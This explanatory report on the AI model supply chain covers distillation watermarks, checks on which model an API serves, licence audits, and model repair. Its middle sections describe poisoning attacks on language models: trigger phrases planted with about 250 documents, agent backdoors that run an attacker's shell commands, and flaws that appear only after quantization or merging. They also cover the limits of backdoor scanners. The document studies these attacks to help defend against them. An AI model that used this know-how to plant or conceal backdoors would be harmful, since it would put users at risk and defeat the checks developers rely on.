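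A watermark can reveal distillation only if it is in the text that the student learns from. A text watermark uses a secret key to make the teacher slightly favour certain tokens in each context. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count those tokens. *TextSeal* (2026) tested three watermarks and found that, with each one, a student trained on a watermarked teacher's solutions to mathematics problems picked up a detectable preference for the same tokens. In a similar experiment, *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that students of an unmarked teacher tested positive slightly more often than the intended 1%, so testers should also run the test on such students before accusing anyone. *Watermark Basins* (2026) identifies several things that weaken this kind of evidence, such as rewriting the teacher's answers before training on them.

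Distillation is much harder to prove without a watermark. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) calls the general question "quite difficult" and instead compares the suspect model with an earlier version of itself. The comparison shows which possible teacher's answers the newer version has become more likely to give. The suspect model's developer may be the only one who has that earlier version.

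### Checking which model an API is running

A host can save money by quietly running a smaller or more heavily quantized model than the one it sells. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, check for this by sending the same prompts to the API and to a copy of the model that they run from the published weights. They then count the positions at which two replies have the same token or character, and compute

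$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}.$$

Here $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average number of matches between two replies from the reference copy, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ the average between two from the API, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ the average between one of each. If these are 12, 15 and 9, then $D$ is 9. If the API is running the same model in the same way, all three averages should be about equal and $D$ close to 0. Shuffling the replies between the two groups and recomputing $D$ gives a p-value, much as with the hidden units.

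With 25 prompts and 10 replies to each (250 API calls), the test detected typical changes such as quantization or watermarking 77% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Each audit cost less than a dollar. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models failed the test. Some of the failures were large, but a failure shows only that the outputs differ, not that the host has swapped the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test, also from 2025, that needs only one API reply per prompt but typically about 100 from the reference copy.

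For a closed model, the tester has to use the official API as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited resellers that offer cheap or unrestricted access to models such as GPT-5. It found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints (a model as sold by a particular service) from three of them. For 11 of the 24, a fingerprinting program that infers a model's identity from its answers did not identify the advertised model. Two services selling GPT-5 gave answers that looked more like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, than those of GPT-5.

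To measure their methods' error rates, the researchers set up six endpoints, three honest and three dishonest. The fingerprinting program wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. The sampling test of Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged 5% and missed 19%. At a 3% error rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints should fail, so eleven failures are far too many to be chance. But four of the eleven don't look like fraud, because the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one being sold, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller has no obvious reason to supply a better model than the customer paid for.

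The audit also shows that a correctly identified model can perform much worse through a reseller. The program identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, but their versions got about 37% of medical exam questions right, while Google's own API got 84%. An integrator selling a medical app would care more about this drop than about the model's name. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause.

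A careful cheat would replace only some of the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of queries needed to catch this as

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of requests that go to the substitute, $q$ is the chance that one substituted answer gives itself away, and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of missing the fraud. If $q$ is one half and $\delta$ is 5%, the tester needs about 60 queries when the host diverts a tenth of the traffic and about 600 when it diverts a hundredth. Quantization is harder to catch than a different model, and the same paper found that success depends on the model and the choice of prompts. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study that judged output tests unreliable against both quantized and partial substitution.

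Hosts that cooperate can offer stronger evidence, such as attestation from protected hardware. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptography to check the computation behind a small sample of requests. This reduced the host's throughput by less than 1%, but a dishonest host is unlikely to agree to this check.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without saying that it was built on another company's model. Users then found references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that Kimi K2.5 accounted for roughly 25% of the total computing work and Cursor's own training accounted for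 the rest.

In a public reply quoted on Willison's blog (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". Moonshot added that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

The references alone were weak evidence of ancestry. A product can mention Kimi because it offers Kimi as an option, for example, or because its developers trained on Kimi's answers. Outsiders couldn't run any of the weight tests because Cursor hadn't published Composer 2's weights. The question was settled when Cursor and Moonshot both said that Composer 2 was derived from Kimi. Ancestry alone doesn't show whether a developer had permission to use the parent model, and by Moonshot's account Cursor did. Ancestry still matters to users and rights holders, partly because some licences require credit.

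The tests might not have worked even if Cursor had published the weights. Robinson's figure implies that Cursor's training used about three times as much compute as the base model's, while Llemma's extra training used less than two fifths as many tokens as Llama 2's. But compute is a poor guide to how far the weights moved, because much of the compute in reinforcement learning, which Cursor used, goes to generating answers.

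### False accusations and who should run the tests

Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake a lineage tool can make. Their program reports a match only at an estimated probability of 90% or more, and calls anything between 50% and 90% unresolved. It also shows how similar unrelated models are. They added this comparison after a dispute in July 2025, when an anonymous group published a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. People argued over this figure for days before someone showed that unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

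A p-value here is the chance of seeing a match at least this strong between unrelated models, not the probability that the accused is innocent. It is therefore weaker evidence when the tester has searched through many suspects. Somebody who compared one base with 3 million unrelated models and reported every p-value below 0.01 would wrongly flag about 30,000 of them. The weight tests give such small p-values for real relatives that the tester can set a far stricter threshold and still detect them. Most tests based on outputs can't do this, so they are better for deciding whom to investigate than for accusing anyone in public.

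The owner of the supposed original usually has the best evidence and the strongest motive to find a match. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) proposes that the owner hand its logs of the suspect's queries to a separate auditor, who runs the test and reports a p-value. The auditor would still have to check that the owner hadn't chosen the logs selectively. Researchers can also have a stake in the result. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the 2024 API audit, is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine hosts it covered. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his connection and says that no host saw the results before publication.

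The hub is probably the best place to run a first check on weights, because it already has the files and has no stake in most disputes. At two minutes per model, three computers could scan a day's uploads to Hugging Face. The hub could show the result beside the declared base model and let the uploader object. Others can also easily repeat weight tests, as long as the files stay online.

API tests suit the customer better. An integrator can use prompts from its own product, which are harder for a host to recognise as a test than a well-known benchmark. Zhang and colleagues didn't tell the resellers about their audit, because the resellers might have changed what they were serving. A pass covers only the days when the tester collected the replies, so the integrator would have to keep testing for as long as it uses the API.

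## Flaws carried in the weights and how they are fixed

Engineers can know a model's ancestors without knowing whether any ancestor is flawed, or whether anyone can repair the flaw. Unlike a bug in ordinary code, a flaw in learned behaviour has no faulty line, and it may not appear every time the model runs.

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Suppose the medicine model gives the wrong dose with probability $p = 0.005$, or once in 200 answers. Someone who asks $n$ times sees the error at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. This probability is only 39% after 100 attempts and reaches 95% after about 600. Rewording the question can also change $p$.

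### Poisoning, backdoors and inherited weaknesses

Data poisoning means putting harmful examples into a model's training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, but it can also make a model worse in general, without any trigger. An inherited weakness is a flaw that a derivative model gets from its parent, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. One example is vulnerability to certain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse.

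Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in model files, which traditional malware scanners can look for, from poisoned weights, which contain no code.

Triggers can also arise by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a research programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It describes models that learned false shortcuts from their data, such as always associating cows with grass. It warns that attackers may be able to exploit these shortcuts just like planted triggers. If the medicine model gave wrong doses only for one brand of painkiller, the engineers might never learn whether someone had sabotaged it.

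### How much poison it takes

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to plant a fairly harmless behaviour, in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise writes normally.

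The researchers detected gibberish by measuring perplexity, $e^{\bar{L}}$, where $\bar{L}$ is the average loss per token. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing from, and an increase of more than 50 after the trigger means the text is visibly broken. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 for models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

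The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the data in fine-tuning too. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to drop its refusals after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. Someone who modifies a model therefore can't rely on a large dataset to dilute a few poisoned examples.

The study didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. It also thinks the main obstacle for attackers was getting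 documents into a particular developer's data, rather than the number they needed.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more harmful attack. They poisoned the pretraining data of models meant to become command-line agents, so that a trigger would make the agent run an attacker's commands on the user's machine, and then gave the models clean post-training. The model with 4 billion weights produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the prompts containing the trigger, compared with 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 8% per attempt would be enough to give the 92.7% figure. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on capability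 tests, so a developer's usual tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

The 92.7% figure is for a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's own request. For a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, the figure was 10.5%. The main experiment poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as much poison as the 250 documents in the 2025 study. At 0.0005%, roughly the amount in the 2025 study, the largest model still sometimes produced the command.

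It isn't settled whether larger models are easier to poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used poisoned public discussions to make models prefer one named entity over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Perhaps later training overwrites a general preference more easily than a response to a rare trigger, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell. All these models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

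### What derivatives inherit

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, so a flaw can pass from parent to child but not back (*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, 2026). The best evidence that jailbreak weaknesses follow ancestry comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 base models with a billion weights each and gave every one the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on all 150 models and measured how closely each pair agreed on which prompts worked.

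| What the two models share, besides the safety training | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate training runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two models with the same parent had almost the same weak points, while a second training run on the same data produced noticeably different ones. Among 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on a model was also the best on its sibling in 67% of pairs. For models from different pretraining runs, this fell to 27%. The data had more influence on how often attacks succeeded, and accounted for about half of the variation between models.

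These siblings had nearly identical safety training, and a modifier who trains on medical questions changes more than the order of the examples. But Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) also found in *One Leak Away* that adversarial prompts developed on a base model worked better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts developed on unrelated models did. The link can be weaker for models that read images. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that images that break such a base model often fail after full fine-tuning, though its experiments show that derivatives still inherit weaknesses.

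A flaw can also stay dormant in the parent and appear only in a derivative. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor meant to appear after someone merges the model with another. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the attack never succeeded before the model was changed, and succeeded less than 1% of the time after light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. After the model was rounded to 8 bits, the attack succeeded 91.7% of the time with the trigger and 72.5% without it, partly because the rounding damaged the model's ordinary safety training.

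*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) studied flaws designed to appear only after quantization, in four models of about a billion weights. The flaws depended heavily on the quantization method. In one translation model, a flaw designed for 8-bit rounding almost disappeared with every 4-bit method. The language models also lost 4 to 7 points on a general knowledge test before quantization, so a buyer with strict acceptance tests might have noticed a problem. The modifier in the medicine example could still test its own release carefully and miss a flaw that appears only in the repackager's 4-bit copy.

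### Looking for a backdoor

Reese and colleagues describe two main ways to look for a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running it. It is fast but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the programme's most successful approach, but it takes a lot of computing, and the researchers consider large language models an unsolved problem because these models accept so many possible inputs.

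Microsoft's scanner narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger by using text the model has memorized. Prompting a backdoored model with the special markers from its chat template can make it repeat fragments of the poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner tries pieces of this text as triggers and checks for signs of a backdoor, such as output that suddenly becomes much less random. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 20%, which would be far too high for a hub that receives 2,000 models a day.

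Some backdoors leak their training data less readily. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a different backdoor, and only one was related to that backdoor. This tested the idea behind the scanner, not the full scanner.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights for comparing detection methods. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 candidate tokens and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. The test favoured the method, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and the method assumes that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. Some models were so easy to jailbreak that many random tokens worked as well as the trigger, but that is itself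 a good reason not to deploy them.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a method that recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It was tested on two small models, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat it.

None of these methods would find the wrong dose if it had no trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes this point about coding models poisoned without a trigger. The integrator would learn more by asking the app a few thousand realistic questions about medicines and having a pharmacist check the answers.

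### Removing a flaw

Retraining from scratch on corrected data is the surest repair, but few developers would pay for it to fix one flaw. Further training is cheaper but less reliable. Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. Removing parts of the model can do more harm than good. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, components that control which earlier words the model draws on, the success rate of one type of backdoor fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Another type of backdoor got stronger when they removed the most heads. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be sure of having removed a backdoor completely.

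Repair is easier when a user reports a bad answer along with the prompt that produced it. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair program that needs one such report, the model's weights and a small set of clean examples. The program calculates how strongly each token in the prompt affected the probability of the bad answer, and treats the group with the strongest effect as the suspected trigger. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests with and without those tokens, while penalising changes to its other answers. In the paper's tests, this neutralised several kinds of backdoor without much loss of ability. But the program is designed for backdoors that switch off refusals, so it doesn't directly suit the medicine model, which has to give the right dose rather than refuse.

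Developers can also distribute a small patch instead of a whole model. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) train a short sequence of numbers that the software places before every input to steer the model towards safer answers. For Llama 2, the patch adds 0.003% to the number of weights, which would be about 210,000 numbers for a 7-billion-weight model. The flaw remains in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the patch still gets the old behaviour.

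### Replacing or withdrawing a model

An API provider can give every customer a repaired model at once and add a filter while it works on the repair. If there is no good repair, it can withdraw the model, by choice or on a government's order, as happened in the United States in June 2026.

A developer of open weights can't do any of this to copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that after release the company can't add protections to these models or revoke access if attackers fine-tune them to remove refusals.

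End of support also affects API and open-weight models differently. When an API provider retires a model, customers have to move to another one and repeat their tests, which is inconvenient but hard to overlook. An open-weight model keeps working after its developer stops correcting it, so the integrator may not notice for years. Arif and colleagues point out that major releases are expensive and infrequent, so models stay in use with known safety gaps even while their developers still support them.

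An important advantage of open weights is that users can find and fix flaws without waiting for the developer. Microsoft's scanner and the repair program in *Patcher* both need the weights, so customers can't use either on an API model. The provider can run such checks itself, but outsiders have to trust its results. With open weights, a hospital could hire its own experts to inspect a model and repair its copy, even if the developer had gone out of business. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes another patch for fine-tuned models, says such an organisation must choose whether to deploy, block or patch the model, often with incomplete records from the supplier. Being able to make repairs independently is a strong argument for open weights where users have the expertise. A small app company probably doesn't, and would be better protected by a competent API provider that fixes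 flaws promptly.

### A correction on its way to the phone

Suppose the wrong dose comes from the base model. The user complains to the integrator, which has no contact with the developer, so the developer may never hear about the problem. If it does and publishes a corrected base model, the modifier has to notice the release, fine-tune the new model on the medical data again and repeat its tests. An adapter made for the old weights may not work properly with the new ones.

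The repackager, a pseudonymous account with no contract with anyone in the chain, then has to quantize the modifier's new model, but it may have lost interest months ago. The integrator, which pinned the old file's hash, has to test the new copy and change the hash by hand. The user then has to install the app update. If each of the four handovers between developer and user worked 80% of the time, the correction would reach about 41% of users. In practice, it would probably stop at the repackager, or earlier at the modifier, because the developer doesn't know the modifier exists.

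The integrator can avoid most of this. It could add a few lines of ordinary code that check every dose against a table of safe maximums, and ship them the same week. It could also get the modifier's full-precision weights, repair and test them, and make its own 4-bit copy, but the repackager's other users would still have the flawed file.

Warnings about model files also spread poorly. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched for uses of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged for problems such as unsafe file formats. Open-source projects referred to 22.1% of them, and 419 fine-tuned models named one as a parent. The study found no sign, in the code it analysed, that developers verified where a model came from. Some of the projects may be abandoned, but the flags were public and the model names matched exactly. Neither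 could be expected for a flaw in the weights of a renamed, quantized copy. A CVE identifier would give a warning about such a flaw a searchable number, if the flaw qualifies for one.

### What lineage records can contribute

With good lineage records, the developer could find the modifier, the repackager and the integrator, and warn all three directly instead of waiting for the correction to pass down the chain. The records can also help users detect backdoors. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites a detection method that works less well without the base model's weights, so a user has to know which base model to download.

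But a complete record doesn't show that the base model was sound. If somebody had planted 250 poisoned documents on public websites, the developer could list the web crawl that collected them, publish its hash and sign everything truthfully without knowing they were there. Anyone who checked the medicine model's ancestry would find the crawl accurately listed, with no sign that any of it was poisoned.

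## What model licences permit, require and disclaim

The modifier in the medicine example has probably never communicated with the developer of its base model. Their only agreement is the licence, if any, in the developer's repository. Its terms determine whether the modifier may publish a medical model, what the modifier must pass on to the repackager, and whether it can hold anyone accountable for a flaw it inherited.

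### The main types of licence

Most models with a recognisable licence use one written for software. In *open source ai discovery*, a study presented in October 2025, Apache 2.0 and MIT covered 28% of the models sampled, while more than half had an unknown licence. The MIT License lets anyone "deal in the Software without restriction" as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with each copy. Apache 2.0 adds an explicit patent licence and requires anyone who passes on altered files to mark them with "prominent notices stating that You changed the files". Both are called permissive because they let people sell the model, modify it and license their own changes under different terms.

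Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) add a list of banned uses. BigScience, the research project behind the 2022 language model BLOOM, included medical advice on its list. Anyone who redistributes BLOOM or a derivative must impose the same bans on the next user, so a tablet app that used it to give medical advice would probably breach the licence. The licence also has an unusual clause requiring users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model".

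Some companies write their own licences. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission, which Meta may refuse. Everyone else has to follow Meta's use policy. Distributors must include a notice file naming Meta as the copyright holder, as Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* also requires. They must also begin the name of any derivative they release with "Llama", which makes its ancestry visible even if the model card is blank. The Llama 4 use policy requires integrators who build on the model to tell end users about "any known dangers of your AI system", but the licence doesn't require Meta to tell integrators what it knows.

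Moonshot set lighter terms for Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same family as the one Cursor used. It added a single condition to the MIT License, that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. A company can also negotiate its own terms with the developer, as Cursor's host apparently did, in which case the public licence matters much less.

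OpenMDW is a permissive licence for models written by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. It covers the weights and any code, data and documentation the publisher includes, under "all copyright, patent, database, and trade secret rights". It does not restrict a model's outputs. Dolan's *For Approval* (2026) submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative (OSI) on 13 August and reported that NVIDIA had adopted it for 19 models. NVIDIA had previously used custom wording, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. OpenMDW is still rare. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026) found 48 groups of models from 12 publishers using it at the end of August.

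API customers accept terms of service that the provider can revise. In 2025 the business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic barred customers from reverse engineering the models or using the outputs to train competing ones. Both companies also offered an indemnity, a promise to cover customers whom a third party sued for infringing its intellectual property. This would help an integrator whose app reproduced a copyrighted textbook, but it would not cover claims that an app had harmed someone by giving the wrong dose of a drug.

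| Licence | May researchers test and publish? | Must users declare changes and ancestry? | Must users accept updates? | Warranty or indemnity? | Can the developer withdraw permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Yes | Keep the copyright notice and licence; no need to mention changes | No | None | No clause for it |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | Keep notices and mark changed files | No | None from the developer; distributors may offer their own | The patent licence ends if the user sues over patents in the model |
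| RAIL (BigScience) | Yes, outside the banned uses | Keep notices, mark changed files, pass on the bans | Reasonable efforts | None | May restrict use that breaks the licence |
| Llama 4 | Mostly, but not by circumventing safeguards | Notice file, "Built with Llama" label, "Llama" first in the name | No | None; the user indemnifies Meta | Yes, after a breach; the user must then delete the model |
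| Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | Yes | As MIT; very large products display the model's name | No | None | No clause for it |
| OpenMDW 1.1 | Yes | Keep the licence and notices of origin; no need to mention changes | No | None | Rights end if the user sues, claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright |
| API terms (typical) | Within limits | Usually no | Yes, in practice | Usually none for accuracy; some business contracts cover intellectual property claims | Yes |

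Researchers have the most freedom under the permissive licences, which let them attack the model, publish what they find and release a repaired copy without asking anyone. Meta's policy against intentionally circumventing safety measures seems to cover jailbreak research, even when the researcher only wants to report a weakness. Criminals will ignore such a rule, so it mostly discourages people who publish under their own names. API customers who test too aggressively can lose their accounts, though some providers promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith.

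The BigScience update clause is awkward for an integrator that pins a revision to keep malicious changes out. "Reasonable efforts" probably allows the integrator to test a new version before adopting it, but may not allow it to ignore that version for two years. None of the licences in the table for downloadable models obliges the developer to fix a flaw or warn anyone about it.

### Three audits published in 2026

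In February Jewitt and colleagues tested whether permissive labels on Hugging Face came with the licence text and notices they refer to. They had traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application, and kept the 28,724 in which all three had a permissive label (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). They collected the files most likely to contain licence terms, including the README, from each repository and used a program called ScanCode to compare them with a library of known licences. They counted a licence as present if at least 90% of its text was there.

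The full licence text was missing for 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Only 3.2% of the models had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications, which were on GitHub. One likely reason is that GitHub projects usually keep a licence file in the main folder, while Hugging Face publishers usually just fill in a field on the model card. The collection method doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers scanned every file in 1,089 repositories, their shortcut had missed all the licences in only 6.4%.

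They next searched further down the chain for the copyright notices of the few datasets and models with complete paperwork. The notice survived in 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model (27.59%) and 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application (5.75%). The first percentage is based on too few links for its decimals to mean much. The search allowed for differences only in punctuation and capitals, so it would have missed a reworded notice.

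Jewitt and colleagues warn that a missing licence text can put reuse outside the licence and leave the model under ordinary copyright, with all rights reserved. This seems too pessimistic in most cases. A publisher who labels a model "MIT" invites people to use it on well-known terms, and would have a hard time suing those who did. Users also can't preserve a notice that the publisher never supplied.

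The 5.75% figure probably also overstates the number of breaches. Many of the applications presumably load a model by name and contain no copy of the weights. The MIT and Apache notice conditions apply to people who pass on copies. The tablet app, which puts the weights on the user's phone, would have to include the notices, but a program that tells the user's computer to fetch the model from the hub probably wouldn't.

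In July, largely the same team traced licence labels rather than files through 232,270 chains in *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). They found that 62.3% of the chains passed through at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence. A few popular datasets account for much of this, because the study counts them in every chain that uses them. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets produced 89.5% of the links in which a model with a declared licence was trained on a dataset without one.

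The widely used model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache 2.0 label and lists 21 training datasets. Nine of these have no declared licence, and three have share-alike terms, which require anyone who adapts the data to release the result on the same terms. A user who reads only the label would not learn about either problem.

The researchers call it licence laundering when obligations disappear along the supply chain or a licence label appears without a source. In chains where every part had a declared licence, permissive terms reached the application 95.1% of the time, while each more demanding category did so less than 7% of the time. Licences written for machine learning, such as RAIL and Llama's, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder, a code-writing model with use restrictions, and declared a licence, 314 dropped those restrictions.

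But the contrast between 95.1% and 7% partly results from how the study counts. Most applications have permissive licences anyway, so the study nearly always counts a permissive upstream label as preserved, even if the copyright notice is missing. An application's MIT label also normally covers only its own code, and its author may not have meant to relicense the model. Information is still lost, though. If the base model's licence in the medicine example banned medical advice and the modifier labelled its version Apache 2.0, the integrator would see no sign of the ban.

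*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the licence terms of 12,180 GitHub projects that use language models, 3,988 models and 708 datasets. It breaks each licence down into what a user can, cannot and must do, and records a conflict wherever a downstream licence is looser than the one upstream. By this rule, 52% of the supply chains had a conflict.

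The rule is too strict because it treats a licence with no patent clause as a refusal of patent rights, so it counts an Apache 2.0 model built on an MIT one as a conflict. Open-source lawyers generally regard these two licences as compatible, yet pairs of them make up about 23% of the conflicts between programs and models. Many other conflicts involve a missing licence rather than contradictory terms. The researchers also reported 60 conflicts to the projects concerned, which is a better test. Eleven projects agreed that there was a problem, nine disagreed and 40 hadn't answered.

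### Missing licences and security contacts

A copyright notice names someone, so when the licence file is missing, security researchers may also have one fewer person to contact about a flaw. In the February audit, only 4.8% of the permissively labelled models had such a notice. Notices matter most for copies. If the repackager had kept the modifier's and developer's notices, as MIT and Apache 2.0 both require, an engineer with only the 4-bit release could find out who made the earlier versions, even if the repackager had closed its account. Notices are a crude record of a model's lineage that people have a legal reason to keep.

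For original models the inference mostly fails, because many of the publishers without licence files are easy to identify. Jewitt and colleagues separately examined 15 of the most-followed verified organisations, which published 462 of the models and datasets in the audit. Twelve of the 15 had not included the full licence text with any of their models or datasets, and only seven of the 462 had complete paperwork. The 15 included Google, Meta and Microsoft, which can be identified without a licence file. The hub also shows the account that uploaded a model and usually has a page for discussions.

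Naming a publisher in a licence is of little use if the publisher doesn't reply. Although Wang and colleagues picked active, popular projects, two thirds of their reports went unanswered. They also examined 171 licence discussions on model pages and found half still open, compared with 12% in their GitHub sample. Publishers may take security reports more seriously than questions about licences. There seems to be no study of whether reports of flaws fail more often when the licence file is missing. A security contact address in the repository would help more than a line reading "Copyright 2026 Example Labs", which doesn't tell a researcher where to write.

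### Whether copyright protects weights

A copyright licence gives permission to do something that would otherwise be an infringement. If copyright doesn't protect weights, nobody needs that permission, and the developer can't sue for infringement when someone ignores the conditions.

In the United States, copyright protects original works by human authors. A developer chooses the data, the architecture and the training settings, but an automatic process sets the individual weights. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, whose 2024 article Jewitt and colleagues cite, argue that weights are largely not copyrightable and that many restrictions on AI models are therefore legally fragile. A developer could answer that its choices are creative enough for copyright, as the selection of poems for an anthology can be. No US ruling seems to settle the matter. Other jurisdictions have further rights, such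 as the EU's protection for databases, which may or may not cover weights.

Licence drafters try to avoid the question of whether any rights exist in model weights. OpenMDW covers every right that might exist. *The Model License*, another permissive licence for weights, lets users do everything that "would otherwise infringe" the licensor's rights, which works even if the licensor has none. Neither approach creates a right that the licensor could enforce.

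Weights may also contain copies of other people's works, and the owners could object even if the developer's licence permits the use. Courts disagreed about this in 2025. The English High Court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, while a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics. In the United States, much depends on how the developer obtained the data. As Jewitt and colleagues recount, a federal court held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

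### Enforcing use restrictions

Even if copyright does not protect the weights, a developer can impose its restrictions by contract, but a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose the modifier accepted a ban on medical advice and then published its model without mentioning the ban, so the integrator never agreed to it. If copyright protects the weights, the developer could still sue the integrator for infringement. If not, it could probably sue only the modifier, for breach of contract, and would have to prove its losses. US courts also reject some contract claims that merely recreate copyright protection.

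Courts enforce the conditions of open-source licences. Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2008 US decision, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, and a 2024 French decision that awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange. But both cases concerned human-written code, so they are weak evidence of how courts would treat licences for model weights.

API providers are in a much stronger position, since they can close an account without going to court. A hub can remove a model that breaks its base model's licence, although existing copies keep working. Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who depend on compliance to use contracts or gated access, where people must request the files before downloading them. Either would at least give the developer a list of the first recipients.

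### What an "as is" clause covers

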